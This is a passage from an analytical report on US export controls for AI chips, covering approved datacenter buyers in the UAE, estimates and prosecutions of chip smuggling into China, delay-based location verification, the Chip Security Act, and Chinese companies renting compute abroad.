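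The rule does not limit how many chips the listed companies can receive, and it gives no addresses for the Emirati companies. It also does not require the customer lists, security plans or twice-yearly reports that the Data Center Validated End User program required. The May 2025 agreement between the two governments, which the rule cites, may contain such terms. BIS's end-use controls still apply to approved buyers, and the agency has an export control officer in the UAE. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, and if they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it.

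BIS estimated that the changes for the UAE would reduce license applications by about 50 a year. One application can cover thousands of chips, so the number of applications is a poor guide to how much computing power now reaches the country without a license.

The approvals also show how much discretion this approach gives officials. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Reuters, 2026), Freifeld connected the rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran. BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, an investment company backed by the Emirati state. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company with ties to President Trump's family, as CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about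 the rule and its risks to national security. Whatever the merits of the MGX decision, a regulator that approves buyers by name can favor some for reasons unrelated to the security of their datacenters. It has less room to do so with a performance threshold, which is the same for every buyer.

### What happens after approval

After a regulator approves a datacenter, its chips can be moved elsewhere and its customers can change. The 2024 program tried to address this weakness by requiring operators to report significant changes promptly, in addition to filing regular reports, and by allowing BIS to visit them.

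However, the timetable could leave BIS with late or missing information. Suppose an operator secretly removed 500 chips in the first week of January. The report due on January 15 would cover only the period to December 31. The first report to cover the removal would be due on July 15, so BIS might not learn of the shortfall for six months, even if the operator reported honestly. A customer that rented chips from February to April might not appear in any report, because the rule required a list of current customers. More frequent reports would help with both problems but would mean more work for the operator.

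A large datacenter operator has a lot to lose if BIS revokes its approval. It would have trouble buying the next generation of chips, and its existing ones would soon be out of date. The threat of losing approval probably works well on a company that plans to be in business for decades. It does little to deter a shell company that wants a single shipment, but such a company is unlikely to volunteer its customer list to BIS.

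Some details of the rules were less helpful. Under the 2024 rule, the conditions on a chip lapsed if BIS stopped requiring a license to send that chip to the country, so a policy change unrelated to an operator's conduct could free it from its promises. The AI Diffusion Rule stopped counting chips toward a cap once the owner had lost, relocated or resold them. This made sense for broken chips, but it would also have given an operator whose chips disappeared room to buy replacements. However, reselling chips could itself have required a license.

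The 2024 rule provided for periodic reviews of records and allowed BIS to conduct them on site, but it set no interval for them and did not require BIS to publish the results. Outsiders therefore have no easy way to tell whether an approved site passed its last inspection, or whether it has been inspected at all. If visibility is the main reason to regulate datacenters, BIS should publish at least the number of sites it visits each year.

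### Who gets approved

American cloud companies benefited from these schemes. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an American company with computing power equivalent to a million H100s could have placed the equivalent of 70,000 in a single country in the middle group. That is more than the whole country could have bought under ordinary licenses through 2027 without special assurances. A local competitor could have become a national validated end user, but only after its own intensive review. The UAE list has eight American companies and two Emirati ones. The November 2026 rule exempts qualifying American buyers from the new license requirement in five countries if the exporter reports the transaction.

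There are reasonable security grounds for trusting American companies somewhat more than foreign ones. American courts can punish them, and officials can examine their records in the United States. BIS also counted American leadership in AI as a security interest in its own right, and argued that American developers might need to build large clusters abroad to maintain it. But a thief can remove an H100 from an American-owned datacenter in Malaysia as easily as from a Malaysian-owned one, and the owner's nationality doesn't show who is renting the chips.

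BIS also responded to the host countries' objections. A government could double its country's allocation by giving security assurances, and the chips of national validated end users did not count toward the allocation. This probably did not satisfy Poland, a U.S. ally that had to accept limits Germany did not. But the host countries were objecting to location-based control. BIS could have dropped the ranking of countries and set the same requirements for every large operator, American or foreign, whether in Poland, Germany or Malaysia. That would have been fairer, but BIS would have had to inspect many more sites than those of the ten applicants it expected in 2024.

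## What happens when chips are moved, and could anyone tell?

A location-based control works only as long as the chips stay in the country that BIS approved, and many of them leave. In December 2026 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). He also said that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules. Several researchers have estimated how many chips have reached China, but the evidence is poor and their ranges are very wide.

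### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips, because newer chips count as more than one H100. The median would be about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

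Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. For the first, it listed the 2024 and 2025 cases it found in indictments and news investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that total because some allegations may be false and some shipments may never have arrived, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

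The weakest input is the share of smuggled chips that investigators or journalists find out about. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, which implies that the total is four times the number they know about. If they notice only 10 percent, the total is ten times that number, and if they notice 80 percent, it is 1.25 times. The guess draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a reasonable starting point, but nobody knows whether chip smugglers get caught as often as tax evaders.

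There are two other public estimates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024. That was its median figure, and it thought anything from 1 to 40 percent was possible (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the CNAS figures through 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
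|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its model of Chinese dealers from CNAS.

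Epoch AI estimates that smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents to 480,000. The export rules probably contributed. From April to July 2025, the United States stopped NVIDIA from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China during those months.

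Customs records can help check for smuggling without guessing how much of it is detected. In September 2026 Isabel Juniewicz compared the records of China and Malaysia for Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At about $31,000 per chip, the average in the largest American prosecution, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. Some of the gap may not reflect chip smuggling, however, because not every server contains a controlled chip and countries' records often disagree about trade that passes through a third port.

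Individual shipments are much harder to document. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. These records show that the trade exists, but they cover a tiny fraction of the amount Epoch AI estimates.

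### The cases in court

The largest prosecution became public in March 2026, when US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The Justice Department charged him, along with a manager in the company's Taiwan office and an outside broker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. Prosecutors allege the scheme involved about $2.5 billion of servers, which Epoch AI estimates contained roughly 80,000 chips. They say the company that ordered the servers lacked the capacity to store or use that many, and that most of them went on to China. They specifically trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025. The case has not reached a verdict.

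A second case followed within days. *AI Chip Smuggling*, from the British think tank BISI, describes the arrest of three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million and signed false statements that the equipment was not going to China. In *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*, the trade magazine CRN inferred from a purchase order in the indictment that the supplier was probably Supermicro again, and reported that prosecutors had not accused the company of wrongdoing in that case. The model on the purchase order holds eight GPUs, so 750 such servers would contain 6,000.

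The completed cases are smaller. Hao Global, a Texas company, reached a plea deal, and prosecutors believe 1,776 of its H100s arrived in China. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against a group of Americans and Chinese nationals, alleging that they used false paperwork and fake contracts to send NVIDIA chips to China. Epoch AI counts 400 older A100s in that case.

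Hao Global's chips make up less than 1 percent of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. The Supermicro case and the cloud company Megaspeed together account for nearly 90 percent, and no court has ruled on either. The list is therefore a reasonable guide to what investigators suspect, but most of it remains unproven.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power from datacenters in Southeast Asia, reportedly bought more NVIDIA hardware than anyone else in the region. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, from its founding in 2023 to November 2025. When NVIDIA checked the company's sites, it counted servers and racks that held about 86,000 GPUs.

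That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37 percent of the imports. Some could have been in storage, on their way to a site, or in a building NVIDIA didn't visit, so the gap doesn't prove that they went to China. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted none of them.

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Most of that account comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times.

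On December 8, 2026, the Justice Department connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case and added a defendant, Shuwei Shao, the chief executive of a Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military (ChinaTechNews.com, *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). What NVIDIA knew is also in dispute. Huang says the company didn't know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what officials had told it (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026).

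The new charges also mean that Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice in its smuggling estimate. In April, it treated Megaspeed and the buyer in the Supermicro case as separate companies with separate suppliers, and added their chips together. That would be double counting if some of Megaspeed's missing GPUs are the ones Liaw and Shao allegedly diverted. They may still be different chips, since Megaspeed bought from NVIDIA and another server maker, according to earlier reporting.

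In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say that the defendants kept dummy servers, "non-working, physical replicas", to show to inspectors after the real ones had left for China. Inspectors enforcing a location-based control could be fooled the same way if they only counted servers.

### Are whole racks harder to divert?

NVIDIA increasingly sells its best chips in systems the size of a wardrobe. Its GB200 NVL72 joins 72 GPUs in one rack that weighs about 1.4 metric tons, draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. An ordinary server with eight H100s weighs about a tenth as much, draws about 10 kilowatts and is cooled by fans, and a single H100 card fits in a backpack.

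Racks of 72 chips should be a nuisance for small dealers. One vendor told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. That would be only three or four racks, but each buyer would need the plumbing and power supply to run them. Damage in transit and the lack of manufacturer support also matter more when one fault can affect a whole rack.

Racks are less of an obstacle for a large buyer. They come apart into trays with four GPUs each, and a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on chips can also build a liquid-cooled hall. Buyers can also avoid racks by choosing NVIDIA's B200, from the same Blackwell generation, which comes in eight-chip servers that fans can cool. Epoch AI estimates that B200s made up about half of the chips in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI's list of cases gives chip models but doesn't separate servers from racks, so we can't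 tell from it whether smugglers avoid racks. Racks probably raise the cost of smuggling and push it toward bigger, better-organized buyers, but BIS would be unwise to assume they can't be moved.

### Measuring how far away a chip is

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises against relying on satellite receivers, like those in phones, to track chips. Satellite positioning can be accurate to about three meters, but anyone can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment, and the real signal may not get through a datacenter's walls. Methods based on nearby phone masts or wireless networks have similar problems.

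IAPS prefers to measure delay. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the result back. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip answered. Because the number was new, the chip couldn't have prepared the answer in advance. The server also measures how long the exchange took.

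Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and they have to go both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The real distance is almost always shorter, because cables take detours, equipment along the route adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the estimated area larger than necessary, but the chip is still inside it.

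Someone trying to cheat the test can add delay by making the chip wait before it answers, but they can't remove delay, because the signal can't travel faster than light. The test can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one.

A careful official would allow for radio links and some new hollow fibers, which carry signals faster than ordinary fiber, at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. They would extend the 10-millisecond circle to 1,500 kilometers. IAPS also warns about private fiber lines, which avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet. These lines can defeat methods that assume normal internet delays to get a more precise position, but not the simple limit based on the signal's speed. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at about 10 to 1,000 kilometers.

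### A datacenter near Kuala Lumpur

Malaysia is an obvious place to try tracking chips. In 2025 its trade minister said the United States had asked the country to monitor every incoming shipment of NVIDIA chips to make sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025).

Suppose a company near Kuala Lumpur tells BIS that it has 5,000 H100s, and BIS uses a landmark server in Singapore, about 310 kilometers away. The table shows the fastest reply the server could receive over ordinary fiber from each of three places.

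| Location of the chip | Distance from Singapore | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Near Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms |
| Southern Hainan, China | 1,970 km | 19.7 ms |
| Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

If a chip replies in 7 milliseconds, it is within 700 kilometers of Singapore, or within 1,050 kilometers if BIS allows for the fastest possible route. Either way, it isn't in Hainan or Shenzhen. But the 700-kilometer circle also contains Singapore and much of Sumatra, so the result doesn't prove that the chip is in Malaysia. BIS would need another server close to the datacenter to prove that. A chip that replied to a server in Kuala Lumpur within one millisecond would be no more than 100 kilometers away, well inside Malaysia.

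Now suppose that the company secretly sends 1,000 of the chips to Shenzhen. They can't answer Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds, and over real cables they might take 40. A 40-millisecond reply shows only that the chips are within 4,000 kilometers of Singapore, an area that includes both Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen, so BIS can't tell from it where they are. The company might blame a network fault, but repairing a fault would make the replies fast again only if the chips were still near Kuala Lumpur.

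Leaving a small computer in Malaysia to relay the challenge to Shenzhen wouldn't help the company, because the message would still have to travel to the real chip and back before anyone could send a signed reply. Dummy servers wouldn't help either, because they have no working chip and no key.

A landmark server in Hong Kong could prove that a chip was within 300 kilometers if the chip replied within 3 milliseconds, but a smuggler who knew about the server would make the chip answer slowly. It makes more sense to put landmark servers where the chips are supposed to be.

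### Who has tried it?

IAPS illustrates the method with real network measurements in a case study of Japan and China. The measurements support the geometry, but they don't test whether the method works when thousands of AI chips sign replies and someone tries to cheat.

In May 2025 NVIDIA acknowledged that a system to transmit limited data about a chip's location was technically feasible, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). In December 2025 Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built location software and demonstrated it privately. The software estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with NVIDIA's servers. NVIDIA planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and to let customers choose whether to install it. A smuggler would not install it, though an honest operator might well do so to keep track of its equipment.

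The industry has publicly been less supportive of making such features compulsory. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, described the tracking requirements then before Congress as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. His account is easy to believe because NVIDIA had already built a voluntary version. "Untested" also seems fair, at least for a system that must work against customers who want to defeat it.

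IAPS thinks that a software-only system for detecting smuggled chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, about the price of 32 chips in the Supermicro case. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world with good accuracy, and officials could rent them from cloud companies. Investigating alarms would probably cost more than the servers. If 100,000 chips had to respond every week and 1 percent failed to because of repairs or network trouble, officials would have 1,000 failures to explain each week, though many would come from the same few sites.

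### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to address diversion after the sale. A bipartisan group introduced a version in the House a few days later. As of December 9, 2026, the bill was in the House's final version of the annual defense policy bill, which The Business Times expected Congress to pass within days.

The bill often described as a chip-tracking bill may not lead to any tracking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has diverted them. Commerce could require location checks by signal, but it could choose inspections or statements from the companies instead.

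Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text provides only for "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, not a lawyer, argues that inspectors need to arrive at random or at very short notice because otherwise an operator can prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case are a good reason to take this concern seriously. Commerce could satisfy the March text with announced inspections and still miss the kind of diversion that prosecutors have already described.

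### Objections to tracking chips

*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argues that smugglers could disable location signals or send them through intermediaries. That is a good argument against relying on a chip to report its own position. Checks that measure how long a chip takes to reply are harder to defeat, since an intermediary delays the reply and a disabled chip doesn't reply at all. A smuggler's best attack is to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device that stays in Malaysia. NVIDIA keeps the key on the chip, where it is small and difficult to reach, but a well-equipped laboratory might be able to extract it. If every chip has a different key, the laboratory has to repeat the work for each one.

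IAPS concedes that moderately or highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate the system, but expects a central register of chips to make large-scale cheating impractical for most groups without the resources of a state. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware controls should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than prevent it entirely. This seems the right standard here, because signs of tampering, like a broken seal on a nuclear store, show inspectors where to investigate even if they don't identify who was responsible.

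Hoefer also worries that the feature would be a security hole. Any software that accepts messages from outside can have bugs, and a list of where the world's AI chips are would be valuable to an attacker. Supporters reply that a landmark server never needs access to the customer's data or programs, and that the delays it measures reveal only a rough location. Operators could also pass the messages through their own firewalls, which would add a fraction of a millisecond of delay. These safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it. The register of chips needs particularly good protection because it would hold more information than the delay measurements reveal.

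Foreign customers may not trust American chips that communicate with an outside server. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches. China has an obvious interest in opposing measures meant to keep chips out of the country, but a ministry in Malaysia or the Gulf might have the same worry and could consider buying from Huawei.

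If a chip fails the location test and BIS only asks the customer about it, the customer gives up little. IAPS discusses a stronger version called region locking, which would slow or disable a chip that couldn't verify its location. This would make a smuggled chip much less useful, but customers would have good reason to object, because it would also give someone outside their country the power to shut down a hospital's or a government's computers.

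Many of the chips already abroad seem to have the necessary hardware, and James Petrie, a chip security specialist who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that the update would not be much work for NVIDIA. BIS could ask approved operators to install it, but it can't make the holders of several hundred thousand smuggled chips in China do the same. A location requirement would therefore do more to slow future smuggling than to find chips that have already been smuggled. Slowing future smuggling still matters because chips lose value quickly.

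Hoefer's last complaint is that honest companies would bear the burden while smugglers carried on. Honest companies would certainly send most of the responses, but the system is meant to work that way, so that officials could concentrate on sites that stopped responding. IAPS adds that reliable checks could reduce the need for broad export bans and country-level licensing. A Malaysian operator might prefer a weekly signal to a long license review, if BIS made licensing easier in return.

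### What a location check would fix

The biggest gain from weekly checks would be speed. BIS would know within days that 500 chips had stopped responding, whereas under the Data Center Validated End User program it might have waited six months for the operator's report, which is long enough to ship the chips, install them and finish training a model. BIS still wouldn't know whether the chips were in Shenzhen, in a warehouse or broken, and would need people to go and look.

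A location check would also work much better for a rule that keeps chips out of China than for one that distinguishes between neighboring countries. The Malaysian state of Johor, which has many datacenters, is across a narrow strait from Singapore. Delay measurements could easily show that a chip was in one of the two and not in China, but they might not show which. BIS could accept that uncertainty under its November 2026 rule, which requires licenses for both countries. Under a rule that favored Singapore over Malaysia, BIS would need inspectors or a landmark server extremely close to the chips.

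Measuring response times would not detect some violations. If the Malaysian company sold its H100s to a Chinese-owned firm and left them in the same room, that would be an in-country transfer, but the chips would still respond in 7 milliseconds. The same is true if it kept the chips and rented them to a customer in Shanghai. Chips on a network with no outside connection couldn't respond at all, even if they belonged to a defense ministry that was following the rules. BIS would have to exempt such customers or inspect them in person.

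Without region locking, an H100 in Shenzhen works just as well after it stops responding to location checks. The threat of losing future supplies does little to deter a front company that needs only one large shipment, so BIS would have to release chips in smaller batches and wait for each batch to respond from the right place before approving the next.

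## Does the location of the chips matter if they can be used from anywhere?

A company in Shanghai can train models all year on an H100 in Malaysia that passes every location check. It needs only a contract, a fast internet connection and a way to pay. Location may still matter, depending on what BIS wants to prevent, because renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for some purposes and much worse for others.

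### Training a model from another country

Suppose that a lab in Shanghai wants to train a model with 395 billion parameters, the size in NVIDIA's illustration, at a datacenter near Kuala Lumpur. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Contract: the lab, or a subsidiary, leases a certain number of chips for a certain period. Anyone can rent a few chips on a website with a credit card, but a lease for thousands usually takes negotiation and a deposit.
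2. Login: the provider issues digital keys to the lab's engineers, who connect from Shanghai over an encrypted link and install their own software.
3. Data transfer: the lab uploads its training text. Fifteen trillion tokens at four bytes each come to 60 terabytes, which a line carrying 10 gigabits per second can deliver in about 13 hours.
4. Training run: the engineers start the program and watch its progress on their screens. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which it can resume after a fault.
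5. Download: the finished model fills 790 gigabytes, and the same line can carry it to Shanghai in under 11 minutes.

None of these steps requires anyone from the lab to go near the chips. Carrying the data there in person can make sense, though, since sending 5 petabytes of video over that line would take 46 days. In March 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 NVIDIA servers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by Asia Times. If these were ordinary eight-chip servers, they contained about 2,400 chips. The engineers planned to take the finished models home. The Journal found no apparent violation of the law, and Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was checking the press accounts to find out what had happened.

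The delay in communicating over long distances doesn't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using overseas chips for large training runs, though ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that it probably does. The chips have to exchange results very quickly, but they do so inside the datacenter. Engineers in Shanghai only send occasional commands, and it makes little difference if one takes a tenth of a second to arrive. Delay would be a serious problem if a company split one training run between Malaysia and China.

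### Who has to be in the building?

A datacenter needs people on site to install servers, connect cables and replace broken parts, but administrators can do most other work remotely. Servers usually contain a small separate computer that lets an administrator restart the machine or reinstall its software over the network, even after the main system has crashed.

Large training runs are often interrupted, but software handles most of the faults. Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, and only three interruptions in that period needed significant manual work. GPU problems caused nearly 59 percent of the unexpected interruptions, or about 246. If each of those had permanently disabled a different eight-chip server, Meta would have lost 12 percent of the servers used in the run. An operator with enough spares could therefore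 finish a two-month run without sending anyone in, though after a year or two without repairs the site would be in poor condition.

From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept 864 ordinary servers in a sealed steel vessel on the seabed off Orkney, where no technician could reach them. They failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable servers on land. AI servers run hotter and fail more often, so the result may not carry over to them, but the trial shows that a datacenter can run for years without a visit.

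So the people and companies involved can be in different countries. A Japanese fund could own servers in Malaysia that a Singaporean company operates for a customer in Shanghai, while a local contractor changes parts.

The extreme case is a chip in orbit. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100, and it later reported using the chip to train a tiny language model on the works of Shakespeare. The EAR already have rules that would apply to a datacenter in orbit. Launching a payload into space is not an export, although sending it to a foreign launch site is. A chip in orbit has no country of destination, so after launch the rule depends on who controls the spacecraft. An American owner makes an export by transferring the spacecraft's registration, control or ownership to someone in China or to a Chinese national. Selling computing time to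 a Chinese company would presumably not count, because the owner would still control the spacecraft.

### What Chinese companies rent

The largest known customers are big technology companies with ordinary commercial contracts. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their models in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies typically leased datacenters that non-Chinese companies owned and operated. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was assembling more than $2.5 billion worth of Blackwell systems outside China through Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean provider. Trivium China's *ByteDance taps cloud loophole to access Nvidia chips* (2026) notes that these systems were for both AI research and serving ByteDance's customers worldwide.

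Other cases are less clear. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American ones. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining NVIDIA's best chips illegally and of using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rent chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*), almost four years after the agency began restricting these chips.

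The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American AI chips runs through datacenters in the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). It attributes most of that to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of the chips may be for TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent, and not for a Chinese AI lab.

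In April 2026, ChinaTalk made the most detailed estimate of the total. Its analyst listed the overseas clusters known to serve Chinese companies, gave each a range of sizes, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The table shows the result alongside ChinaTalk's estimates for China's other sources of computing power.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents, median | Range |
|---|---|---|
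| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million |

On these figures, China rents a little over a third of its AI computing power, more than it gets from any other source. The biggest uncertainty is the size of one cluster in Johor that the American company Oracle provides for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say.

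*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is all the compute King thinks is available to rent worldwide, so it would be right only if Chinese companies were renting all of it. The lower figure is the sum of reported deals, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. This somewhat supports ChinaTalk's estimate, but both rely on press reports and would miss the same secret contracts.

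### Why location might not matter

The argument against location-based control is that BIS restricts chips because of what people can do with them, and the same chips can produce the same model in Johor or Shenzhen. If a Chinese lab can rent what it can't import, the restriction changes who owns the chips and collects the rent, but the lab still gets its model. Ansari points out that the controls are based on the assumption that restricted companies can't get equivalent computing power through the cloud, but do nothing to prevent it.

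The rules have even favored renting over buying. China can't buy Blackwell chips, and the licenses for the older H200 reportedly limit each customer to 75,000 chips. King notes that cloud customers faced no such cap and could rent Blackwells.

People who disagree about much else accept that using chips remotely is similar to having them. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between the two, and called remote access "a feature of the last policy", according to Rogelberg. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had opened the hearing by calling Chinese developers' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if Huang is right, it doesn't follow that BIS should stop restricting exports, because it could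 restrict renting as well, which Scott seems to want.

### What a renter doesn't have

A company that rents chips depends on a provider that can shut off its account, limit how many chips it uses, raise the price or decline to renew. The provider also has to meter usage to bill the customer. And if the chips are in Malaysia, the Chinese government can't send soldiers to seize them.

Chinese companies seem to take this risk seriously. In November 2026, Reuters reported that some were contacting datacenter operators about reserving capacity abroad before the United States tightened its rules. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) cautions that Reuters relied on three unnamed people. But a customer who could lose access has a reason to hurry that a company with its own H100s in Shenzhen would not have.

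*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that since BIS issued its rule that month, some datacenter operators that rent to Chinese companies have been looking for buyers for their NVIDIA hardware, and banks have paused lending to such projects. The rule has no comparable effect on the several hundred thousand smuggled chips that are probably already in China.

Suppliers can also apply pressure without a new law. NVIDIA reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). The limit is loose, since a provider could still earn 49 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers, and a large provider could rent them many chips.

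Renting may also give the United States useful intelligence. Tan notes that American surveillance law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. He thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries. If so, Chinese companies make the least use of the computing power that American agencies could most easily monitor.

### How much can a provider prevent?

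Cutting off a customer works only while the customer still needs the chips. Once the lab in Shanghai has downloaded its model, nobody can take it back. If the provider closes the account halfway through the run, the lab loses time but can resume elsewhere from the last checkpoint it downloaded. A checkpoint is several times larger than the finished model because it includes the extra numbers the training method keeps for each parameter, but the line in the example could still carry one in an hour or two.

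A run can also finish before anyone has looked into it. Tan plays down the INF Tech case on the grounds that 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is fair for the largest models of 2026. But the Chinese company DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, one of the best openly available models when it came out in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of work on H800 chips, which calculate about as fast as H100s. ChinaTalk counts a B200, a common Blackwell chip, as about 2.5 H100s, so:

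2,300 × 2.5 = 5,750 H100-equivalents

2,800,000 ÷ 5,750 ≈ 487 hours, or about 20 days

INF Tech reportedly used its chips for financial and scientific applications, and the calculation assumes that it could have used them as efficiently as DeepSeek did. Still, the start-up could have trained a very capable model on rented chips, possibly before officials had responded to a letter about the rental.

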